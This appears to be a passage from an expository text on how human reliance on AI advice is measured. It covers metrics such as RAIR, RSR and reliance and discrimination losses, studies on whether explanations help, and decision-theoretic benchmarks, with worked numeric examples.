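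Traditional overreliance and underreliance take into account whether answers are right or wrong, but they are also affected by coincidental agreement. The person who ignores the AI has an overreliance of 50%, because they happen to make the same mistake on half of the AI's errors. Accuracy after initial disagreement excludes cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer, but it combines correct decisions to switch to the AI's answer with correct decisions not to. It is 67% for both teams, and it would also be 67% for someone who copied every piece of advice.

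RAIR and RSR separate the two teams, but only as a pair. Always following the AI gives a RAIR of 1, and never following it gives an RSR of 1. A person who switches in a fixed share p of disagreements, no matter who is right, has a RAIR of p and an RSR of 1 − p, so the two add up to 1. Anything above 1 is a sign that people can tell good advice from bad:

discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 1

This equals the switching rate when the AI is right minus the switching rate when it is wrong. The compliant team switches 90% of the time when the AI is right and 80% when it is wrong, a difference of 10 points. The selective team switches 60% and 20% of the time, a difference of 40 points. The compliant team makes up for its poor discrimination by following the AI more often, which works here because the AI is right in two out of three disagreements.

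The compliant team would do worse than the selective team on a different mix of questions. Suppose only the person is right on 15 questions, only the AI is right on another 15, and the other 70 are unchanged, so that each scores 75 working alone. With the same RAIR and RSR as before, the compliant team scores 76.5 and the selective team 81. A team's accuracy on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after the AI changes or the cases get harder.

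Two further kinds of measure are less common. The dominance view uses odds ratios. Let L be the number of right first answers that people lose to wrong advice, K the number they keep against it, and N the number of cases. Then

automation bias = [L / (N − L)] ÷ [K / (N − K)]

A value above 1 means that people follow wrong advice more often than they reject it. Automation bias is 4.3 for the compliant team (L = 8, K = 2) and 0.23 for the selective team (L = 2, K = 8). The companion measure, detrimental algorithmic aversion, compares the wrong first answers that people keep despite right advice with those they give up for it. It is 0.09 for the compliant team and 0.64 for the selective team, which reverses their ranking.

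For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If someone values a house at $200,000, sees the AI's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. Like the switch fraction, this weight measures how far people moved toward the AI's answer, but not whether they should have.

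### What explanations did to reliance

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR together with an experiment on 200 online workers. For each of 16 hotel reviews, workers judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw the advice of a support vector machine (an older type of classifier), and could then revise their answer. Half the participants also saw the words that LIME scored as important. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. They did not give participants a figure for the model's accuracy, and they gave no feedback during the main task.

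Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR fell slightly from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not a significant change. Accuracy with the AI was 53.9% without explanations and 56.3% with them, also not a significant difference, and neither group was significantly more accurate than people's unaided first answers. Schemmer and colleagues still consider the result encouraging, arguing that RSR would also have fallen significantly if explanations had only made people more compliant.

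The data are too imprecise to support that argument. Pure compliance would have lowered RSR by about 9 points, matching the rise in RAIR. The reported test implies a 95% interval for the change in RSR from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, which includes a fall of 9.

They also take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the switching rates suggest otherwise. Without explanations, people switched to the AI in 29.6% of disagreements where it was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished the two. RSR was high because they seldom switched. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%. This may be a real improvement, but the difference is too uncertain to confirm it. The doctors in the endoscopy study of bleeding distinguished the two far better, switching in 37% of disagreements where the AI was right and 15% of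 those where it was wrong.

By contrast, a more recent experiment showed the advice from the start and used an AI that was usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 12 of the 16. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone.

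With no first decision, RAIR and RSR are not available. The researchers used a scheme from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, who divide final decisions into correct adherence (following right advice), wrong adherence (following wrong advice), correct overrides (rejecting wrong advice) and wrong overrides (rejecting right advice). As shares of all cases, these add up to 100%, and

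final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

The car buyers rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. Even the best of the four groups scored only 66.9%, while always following the AI would have scored 75%.

Explanations raised accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without (p = .007). They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without (p = .515). The gain came from people following correct advice more often, and there was no sign that they got better at catching errors.

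Accuracy can rise even if people get no better at telling when the AI is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time and someone follows it on a randomly chosen share p of cases, that person is right on 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) of the cases, or 0.25 + 0.5p. Each 10-point increase in the share of cases where they follow the AI therefore raises their accuracy by 5 points. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can improve decisions solely by making people follow more advice.

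In the car experiment, explanations raised overall agreement with the AI from about 67.5% to 71.5%. If people had agreed more often regardless of whether the AI was right, those 4 points would have raised accuracy by 2 points, most of the observed 2.9-point gain. The remaining 0.9 points might reflect a slightly better ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between the two (p = .387). Wrong advice made up only a quarter of the decisions and came from only 16 different listings, so the test is not strong and cannot rule out a modest change in either direction.

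The separate verdicts are a clearer case of persuasion. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). People took the agreement as confirmation, but it did not indicate whether the advice was right. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

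Casolin and colleagues tested explanations that used highlighted features, similar examples, or both on 274 participants. None improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that contained examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

### How little the studies agree

Researchers seldom measure reliance in the same way. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and ended with 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, after dropping many that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Ten of the 22 took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. No single measure appeared in all of them:

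| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

Of the studies listed, only two reported both overreliance and RAIR, so there is little basis for translating results from one measure into the other. Five reported overreliance but not underreliance, so an interface that made people reject all advice would have looked perfect in those studies.

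Papers may calculate overreliance differently, so a reader who compares their rates has to check the denominator first. For the compliant team, traditional overreliance is 18 out of 20 wrong pieces of advice, or 90%. If overreliance means giving up a right answer, it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides those 8 cases by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 27%.

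Papers also define "appropriate reliance" differently. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely appropriately if the team achieves synergy. By that definition, neither the compliant nor the selective team relies appropriately on the original 100 questions, because each team's score of 80 only equals the AI's. Both rely appropriately on the second set, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. A stricter formula listed in *Under what influence* requires both RAIR and RSR to equal 1. Mishra and colleagues use the term to mean the correctness of the final decision, which is the same as accuracy. They could therefore report that explanations increased appropriate reliance while warning readers not to conclude that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

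According to Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found that their intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it did harm, and six found no clear effect. Because there are so many definitions of appropriate reliance, readers can learn little from such a tally about which interventions work.

### Problems with a first decision

Measuring RAIR and RSR requires people to decide before they see the advice, which may change how they respond to it. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions lack this step, and that people may anchor on their first answer. The veterinary radiologists who gave their own answer first, for example, rarely changed their minds. Sequential experiments may therefore underestimate RAIR and overestimate RSR for workplaces where people see the advice from the start.

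Researchers can get around this by using a control group and calculating the acceptance rate described earlier (the actual shift towards the AI's answer divided by the possible shift) separately for right and wrong advice. In the 100 questions, when the AI is right, unaided people give its answer 75% of the time and the compliant team gives it 97.5% of the time. The rate is 22.5 / 25, or 90%, which is the team's RAIR. When the AI is wrong, the figures are 50% and 90%, so the rate is 40 / 50, or 80%, which is 1 minus the team's RSR.

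A concurrent study with a control group can estimate both quantities without asking anyone for an initial decision before showing them the AI's prediction. The estimates assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

### Too few cases

RAIR uses only 20 of the original 100 questions, and RSR uses only 10. A participant who answered 20 similar questions would have about four cases for RAIR and two for RSR, so their RSR could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the AI were right 98% of the time, most participants would have no cases for RSR, so their ratio would be undefined.

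Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by making half the advice wrong. Participants were right on about 55% of the reviews at first, so each ratio still had only about four cases per person. Making half the advice wrong also changes the task, because a reader of hotel reviews should nearly always follow a model that is right 86% of the time, but following one that is right half the time is no better than tossing a coin. Reliance rates from such an experiment may not carry over to a system that makes few errors.

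Pooling all participants' cases gives steadier figures but does not make participants comparable. For someone who gets most questions right alone, RAIR counts only their hardest questions, while for a weaker participant it also counts many easy ones. Two people who are equally good at judging advice could therefore have different RAIRs.

All of these measures also require advice that is either right or wrong, and a person doing the same task as the AI. Clinical experiments usually meet that condition by using a yes-or-no diagnosis. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that evaluations that use measures of trust and reliance to assess clinical systems may be falling into a "trap". The problem is clearer with generative AI. If a model drafts a report with nine sound paragraphs and one false one, and the editor keeps eight of them, none of the eight patterns in the table describes what happened.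 Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had barely begun to develop measures for such outputs.

### When sensible reliance turns out badly

A deeper objection to grading reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right is that the grade can depend on chance. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. By the usual definition, a lender who accepted both predictions relied appropriately on the AI for the borrower who repaid and overrelied on it for the one who defaulted, even though the lender had no way to tell the applications apart.

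Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, following the AI is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person and inappropriate otherwise. In their example, a person is usually right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI makes a sensible choice, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

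Whether it is sensible to follow the AI depends on what the person knows, and Fok and Weld describe several cases. If the person knows only each partner's past accuracy, the best policy is to always follow the one with the better record, which can never produce synergy. Knowing about the particular case helps more. For instance, photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it goes wrong there. The advice itself can also be informative. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, its alarms deserve more trust than its all-clears.

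Outcome-grading can also miss large differences in how well people do. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognise exactly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise work alone, where Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Avery ends up with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, because rejecting wrong advice counts as appropriate even if the person's own answer is also wrong. (RSR avoids this particular problem, since it covers only cases where the person was right to begin with.)

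The objection about luck applies more to judging individuals than to comparing groups. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to see explanations or not, both groups should get about the same share of unlucky cases, so luck adds noise without favouring either group. But luck still makes a perfect score the wrong target. Suppose 100 applications look identical and 90 of the borrowers will repay. The best possible policy is to approve them all, yet a lender who follows an AI that recommends this will be marked as overreliant 10 times. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people cannot detect random errors, and therefore treat a RAIR and RSR of 1 as a theoretical goal.

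Fok and Weld advise researchers to adopt the strategy-graded definition or drop the term "appropriate reliance", and to judge a team by its overall performance. Performance is the better goal, but it can't be the only measurement, because researchers can't tell from a score of 80 whether a team has the compliant team's problem or the selective team's. Improving the compliant team requires helping people recognise the AI's errors, while the selective team would gain most from accepting more good advice.

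Strategy-grading is also harder because it requires estimating how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, given what the person could see. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) derives a benchmark from a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It uses this benchmark to separate the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to distinguish between cases.

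## Calculating how much an explanation could help

A standard that ignores luck has to be based on what a person could have known when they decided. One such standard, from decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), is the score an ideal decision-maker would expect given the same information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used it in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* to judge how well people use charts. Members of the same group then applied it to AI advice and explanations.

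### A biopsy decision

The method starts by writing the task down as a decision problem. For a doctor who has to decide whether to order a biopsy, the parts are:

- The states are the possible facts: the patient is ill or is not.
- The actions are to order the biopsy or not to.
- The payoff u(a, s) scores action a in state s. Suppose that missing an illness costs 100, an unnecessary biopsy costs 10, and a right decision costs nothing.
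- The prior is the probability of each state before the doctor learns anything about the patient. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients are ill.
- The signal v is the information shown, in this case a scan.

Suppose also that the scans of 100 patients fall into three kinds:

| Scan | Patients | Ill | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot with a ragged edge | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Spot with a smooth edge | 20 | 1 | 5% |
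| No spot | 70 | 2 | 3% |

The rational baseline is the best expected score without the signal, which means taking the same action for everyone:

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

Ordering a biopsy for all 100 patients results in 90 unnecessary biopsies and a total payoff of −900, or −9 per patient. Ordering none misses 10 illnesses and gives a payoff of −10 per patient. The baseline is the higher of the two payoffs per patient, −9.

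The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal agent who sees the signal, knows the chances in the table, and takes the best action for each kind of scan:

R_V = E over v of [ max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] ]

If p is the chance of illness, a biopsy is worth ordering when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above about 9%. The ideal doctor orders one only for the ragged spots. This results in 3 unnecessary biopsies and 3 missed illnesses, a total loss of 330, so the benchmark is −3.3. The doctor would have six errors if graded by outcome, but nobody who had only the scan could expect to do better.

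The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 5.7 per patient, is the value of information. Wu and colleagues describe it as the room for improvement on the task.

Real doctors will usually fall short of the benchmark. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) separates four reasons. A doctor might be wrong about how common the illness is (prior loss), misread the edge of the spot (receiver loss), read it correctly but adjust their estimate too little (updating loss), or know that the chance is only 5% and order the biopsy anyway (optimisation loss). A clearer image would help with receiver loss but not with optimisation loss. The division makes sense only if participants know the payoffs and have enough information to work out the chances.

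### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own and the AI's. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better on average. A team that scores above this baseline has achieved synergy. The benchmark is the score of an ideal agent who sees each case and both recommendations, then picks the recommendation more likely to be right.

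Reliance is then a probability:

γ = Pr(the final decision follows the AI, given that the person and the AI disagree)

The appropriate level of reliance is the ideal agent's γ, which is how often it follows the AI. A person overrelies if their γ is higher and underrelies if it is lower, so these terms no longer apply to single decisions.

Following the AI at the right rate isn't enough, because a person may follow it in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, the framework adds an ideal agent who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but who chooses the best cases in which to do so. Call this agent's score Rᵐ, the person's actual score B, the benchmark R, and the value of information Δ = R − R_∅. Then

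reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

The compliant and selective teams from the earlier example both scored 80 out of 100. In each team, the person and the AI disagreed on 30 questions, and the AI was right on 20 of them and the person on the other 10. Suppose that 20 of these questions were routine, with the AI right on 18, and 10 were unusual, with the person right on 8. If people can tell the two kinds apart, the ideal agent follows the AI on routine questions and the person on unusual ones. It scores 60 + 18 + 8 = 86, against a baseline of 80.

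The compliant team followed the AI in 26 of the 30 disagreements. A team that follows the AI that often does best by following it on all 20 routine questions and 6 of the unusual ones. The AI is then expected to get 18 of the routine questions and 1.2 of the unusual ones right, and the person 3.2 of the other 4, which brings the expected score to 82.4. The same calculation for the selective team, which followed the AI 14 times, gives 81.2.

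| | Followed the AI | Score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant team | 26 of 30 | 80 | 82.4 | 3.6 points (60%) | 2.4 points (40%) |
| Selective team | 14 of 30 | 80 | 81.2 | 4.8 points (80%) | 1.2 points (20%) |
| Ideal agent | 20 of 30 | 86 | 86 | 0 | 0 |

A person who followed the AI in 20 disagreements chosen at random would have no reliance loss but score only about 77.

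The framework was used to re-analyse the LSAT questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which explanations had made people accept more advice, right or wrong. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal agent would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss. Making people more sceptical of the AI in general would therefore have helped little. They needed a way to tell which answers to doubt. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

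In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was only slightly higher than the 87% the model scored alone. Unaided people performed close to chance, so even an ideal agent could gain almost nothing from their answers. According to the re-analysis, the experiment was poorly suited to studying synergy because hardly any was possible.

It also found that highlighted words and a statement of the model's accuracy led to similar reliance loss, but that discrimination loss was lower with the statement. It suggests this is because the statement told people how the model's predictions relate to the truth. That reason is hard to accept as it stands, because the stated accuracy, 87%, was the same for every review and so could not have shown anyone which predictions to reject.

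A third re-analysis covers an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original paper found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction from the start and people who made their own prediction first. According to the re-analysis, people who made their own prediction first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss, effects that can't be seen by comparing accuracy alone.

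### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

Most explanations are computed from the input x and the prediction ŷ. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that such an explanation z is worth nothing to an ideal agent who already has both:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

An agent who has x and ŷ could compute z, so seeing z cannot change the probability the agent assigns to any state. Economists call z a "garbling" of the other signals, meaning that it can lose information about the state but never add any. By the same argument, the prediction ŷ adds no information for an ideal agent who has the input x.

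How much an explanation could help depends on what else the agent can see. Suppose that a model flags every scan with a spot, and that its explanation shows whether the edge is ragged or smooth. A doctor who sees only the flag can do no better than order a biopsy for all 30 flagged patients, which leads to 22 unnecessary biopsies and 2 missed illnesses, an average loss of 4.2 per patient. Adding the explanation lowers the loss to 3.3, an improvement of 0.9. The explanation would not help an ideal doctor who has the scan. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found the same pattern in data on house sales, where SHAP scores added information to the model's predictions but none to the features of the house.

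The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in facts from outside the input, such as a document that a fact-checking system has retrieved. It also assumes an agent who knows exactly how every possible input relates to the outcome. Real people fall short of that, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe how an explanation might help two kinds of imperfect agent:

- A misinformed agent makes errors in estimating the chances. A doctor who puts the risk from smooth spots at 12%, when it is really 5%, will order 20 biopsies that aren't worth it. An explanation helps if people can judge the risk from it more accurately than from the raw scan.
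- A misoptimising agent has the right beliefs but chooses erratically, perhaps because of limited time. An explanation helps if it lets the agent see whether the prediction is likely to be right, and therefore whether to adopt it.

Both kinds of agent need some knowledge of their own to compare with the explanation. Someone who knows nothing about scans or the model has no reason to find "because of the ragged edge" convincing or suspicious. An explanation could help that person only if it included the probability that the prediction is right.

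In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants who saw highlighted words without any prediction were slightly but significantly more accurate than those who saw only the review. Before starting, everyone had seen three practice reviews with the answers. One participant reported noticing that the fake one was full of "my" and "I" and then looking for the same pattern. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might not have helped without those practice reviews.

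### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring an explanation's value in three ways, two of which need no experiment with the explanation. Write H for the person's own judgement:

theoretic value = R(x) − R_∅

potential human-complementary value = R(H, x) − R(H)

behavioural value = B with the explanation − B without it

The theoretic value is how much an ideal agent gains from seeing the input, compared with knowing only the prior. For the scans, it is 5.7. When this value is close to zero, telling cases apart hardly matters, so no explanation of the input can help much.

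The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. Suppose that doctors on their own recommend biopsies for 40 patients, of whom 8 are ill, and that following these recommendations gives a loss of 5.2 per patient. If an ideal agent with both the recommendations and the scans would still have a loss of 3.3, the human-complementary value is 1.9. The other 3.8 of the theoretic value comes from information that doctors already use.

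An experiment measures the behavioural value, which is how much the explanation reduces people's average loss. If doctors who see the scan and the flag lose 4.6 per patient, and doctors who also see the explanation lose 4.1, the behavioural value is 0.5. The explanation closes 0.5 of the 1.3 gap between the doctors' loss and the benchmark. The behavioural value is negative if the explanation increases their loss, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline. For example, if doctors lost 12 per patient without the explanation and 4 with it, the behavioural value would be 8, although the theoretic value is only 5.7.

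In a demonstration with house prices in Ames, Iowa, an ideal agent could use the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the exterior material to reduce the average percentage error by 24.2 points (95% interval 22.4 to 26.1). If the agent already had a person's estimate, the same features could reduce the error by 9.0 points (8.1 to 9.9). The human estimates were simulated with a simple linear formula, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real estate agents.

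The theoretic value is defined by the input, so it is the same for every method of explaining a prediction from that input. In the biopsy example, SHAP scores, similar examples and randomly chosen words all have a theoretic value of 5.7. Researchers can therefore use the calculation to rule out tasks where explanations can't help much, but not to choose the best explanation.

### What random highlights were worth

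Guo, Ustun and Hullman also calculated behavioural values from two published experiments, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In Lai and Tan's experiment, compared with seeing only the predicted label, the gains in accuracy were:

| Explanation added to the prediction | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten highest-weighted words highlighted | about 0.10 |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 0.08 |
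| Ten random words highlighted | 0.07 |

In Bansal and colleagues' task of judging whether reviews were positive or negative, the effects of explanations were close to zero.

Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, so an ideal agent would gain nothing from it. Yet people gained about 70% as much from it as from the real highlights. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't prove that people learned anything from the explanation's content.

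The calculation used earlier for the car buyers suggests that people with real highlights followed the model often enough to score 71.2% even if they could not tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. They scored 72.5%, so telling the two apart can have added only about a point. For people with random highlights, the same calculation gives 67.3%, and they scored about 69%. The difference in how often people followed the model is enough to account for the whole advantage of real highlights over random ones.

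Lai and Tan interpreted that difference more favourably, as a sign that people could take useful information from the highlighted words beyond a "placebo effect". Sensible highlights may have given people better grounds for confidence in the model. If so, they helped by making people trust it more in general, and a single sentence about the model's accuracy did that just as well.

Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the model was right only 50% of the time. These participants still followed its predictions more often, and scored significantly higher, than participants who saw the predictions with no statement about accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

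Following advice more often improves accuracy only if the advice is better than the person's own judgement. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI and the people were about equally accurate, so when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Persuading people to switch would hardly have raised accuracy, and only information about particular cases could have helped. That would explain why explanations raised accuracy in one experiment and not in the other. The teams judging beer reviews scored well below the highest accuracy they could have reached, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference.

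An experiment can separate persuasion from information by giving one group the real explanation and another group a random one that looks like it. The difference between the two groups' results is the behavioural value of the explanation's content. For Lai and Tan's highlights, that value was about 0.03 rather than 0.10.

### Estimating the benchmark for images and text

The biopsy example has three kinds of scan, and the chance of illness for each is known, but real scans and reviews are almost all different. If each of 320 reviews appears once in the data, an agent fitted to that data can memorise which ones are fake and score 100%, even if the texts contain no clue. This overfitting makes the benchmark far too high.

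The usual remedy is to sort similar inputs into groups and let the ideal agent see only the group. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's procedure works like this:

1. Split the data into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Find the best action for each group in the training part.
3. Compare the agent's scores on the two parts.
4. If the training score is too much higher, halve the number of groups and repeat.

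With a tolerance of 1%, for example, 40 groups would be too many if they gave 90% on the training part and 80% on the held-out part. The procedure would stop at 20 groups if they gave 84.0% and 83.5%. For images, a neural network first reduces each picture to a shorter list of numbers.

Unlike memorising, grouping throws away detail, so the benchmark may be too low, and a person who sees the full image might beat it. An explanation computed from the full image could also contain information that the grouped version has lost, and then the proof that the explanation adds nothing would not apply. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore say that experiments should show people the grouped signals too, though a radiologist probably could not work from a group of X-rays.

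*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reports its main results using the memorising agent as an upper bound, then repeats them with grouped inputs as a lower bound. Its conclusions held in both cases. But with the upper bound, discrimination loss includes people's failure to know things that only memorisation could reveal. The finding that discrimination was the larger problem on the LSAT questions is therefore more secure than any estimate of how large it was.

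### Information that only the person or only the AI has

A doctor may have learned something from talking to the patient that isn't in the scan, so the benchmark for the scan alone is no longer an upper limit on the doctor's performance. Treating the doctor's own judgement as another signal solves this, assuming that whatever people know and use shows up in their decisions. If no independent human judgements are available, Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for the person's judgement before showing the AI's advice.

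Asking people for a probability reveals more of what they know than asking for a yes-or-no answer, because some knowledge is strong enough to change the probability but too weak to change the answer. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which people get the highest expected score by reporting what they really believe. One such rule awards 1 − (d − s)², where d is the stated probability and s is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

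In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea. For any signal V and set of decisions D, they define the complementary information as R(D, V) − R(D), the most that V could add to what the decisions already reflect. To estimate it, they train one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal, then compare how well an ideal agent would do with each model's predictions.

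They applied this method to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. People's decisions with the AI's help contained about 30%, so they lacked most of the information value in the AI's predictions. The method can also identify information that people overlook. For example, knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's decisions than to the AI's predictions.

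Ordinary SHAP scores can be large for features that the person has already taken into account. Guo, Wu and colleagues designed a variant, ILIV-SHAP, that scores how much each feature contributes to the information people lack. They tested it on 421 people who each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. Two of the six features appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with rescaled values, so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two AIs would be about equally accurate.

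With the AI that knew more than people did, highlights based on ILIV-SHAP improved the results:

| Shown with the prediction | Reduction in people's average percentage error |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 points |
| SHAP scores | 5.88 points |
| SHAP scores with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 points |

The better-informed AI also reduced errors slightly more overall, by 6.24 points against 5.96, which the researchers take as support for choosing models by their complementary information. But that lead seems to come entirely from the group with highlights, so complementary information seems to have helped only when the display pointed people to it. With the other AI, errors fell by only 5.31 points in the group with highlights. If the groups were similar in size, its other two groups must have averaged about 6.3 points, compared with about 5.9 for the better-informed AI without highlights.

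Guo, Wu and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept because they built the complementary information into the experiment by disguising two features. In practice, a designer would first have to collect human judgements on many cases to find out what people miss.

### Unknown payoffs and a remote ideal

All of these calculations need a payoff for every outcome, and in many real decisions nobody has agreed on the payoffs. Different choices can give very different results. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's own version of the biopsy decision, the payoff is 0 for a necessary biopsy, −100 for an unnecessary one, and −10 for no biopsy, whether or not the patient is ill. With these payoffs, an ideal doctor would order a biopsy only if the chance of illness were above 90%. None of the three kinds of scan indicates a chance that high, so the doctor would never order a biopsy, and the value of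 the scan would fall from 5.7 to zero.

One reply is to repeat the analysis with many payoffs. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe a way to check whether one model is at least as informative as another under every proper scoring rule. If it is, the choice between them doesn't depend on the stakes. If the ranking changes with the scoring rule, someone has to decide how bad a missed illness is compared with a needless biopsy. Hullman and colleagues suggest doing exploratory research on how people in the field weigh these outcomes, then giving those weights to participants in a later experiment.

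They also argue that vague payoffs don't make an experiment more realistic. Participants will guess at different goals, and the researcher will mistake their guesses for errors. Such a study can still show that one group was more accurate than another, but not that either group decided badly.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that the method doesn't cover some decisions. For example, an investor choosing among start-ups that might transform an industry can't rely on past data to predict which will succeed, so there may be no sound way to estimate an ideal agent's score.

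A second objection is that nobody reasons like the ideal agent, who knows every probability and makes no mistakes. Hullman and colleagues reply that they don't expect people to. The benchmark is a fixed reference point, and it remains an upper limit however people reach their decisions. The researchers add that anyone who prefers another standard should justify it just as rigorously.

That reply works for the claim that an explanation can't help. If an ideal agent would gain little from the input, a real person who already does about as well as the baseline has little to gain either. The reply works less well for the claim that an explanation can help, because most of a large gap may come from calculations that no person could do, with or without an explanation. The beer reviews left plenty of room for improvement, but explanations produced none.

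*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) instead compares people with a computational benchmark for decisions under cognitive limits. Such a benchmark would give a more realistic target for explanations. However, the paper notes that researchers have not agreed on the right standard for such limited reasoners, whereas two researchers who specify the same decision problem will derive the same ideal agent.

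## Trust ratings, tests of understanding and simulated users

Measuring an explanation's behavioural value takes an experiment with many participants, so many researchers use easier methods. They ask people whether they trust the AI, test whether people can predict its answers, or replace the participants with a computer program.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ordered such tests by how closely they resemble the explanation's real use:

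- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simplified task, often with lay participants in place of experts.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores the explanation on a formal property, such as how few features it mentions.

The cheaper levels of evaluation are informative only if their results match those on the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend tests without people mainly for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people, though they also allow them when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. They propose finding out which cheaper tests predict real results by building a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in each cell. Every cell would need its own experiment,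 which they admit would be expensive.

### The same explanations on two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a proxy task with a real one. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that predicted whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

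In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds of explanation.

| Task | Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
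|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's decision | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predict the AI's decision | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predict the AI's decision | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
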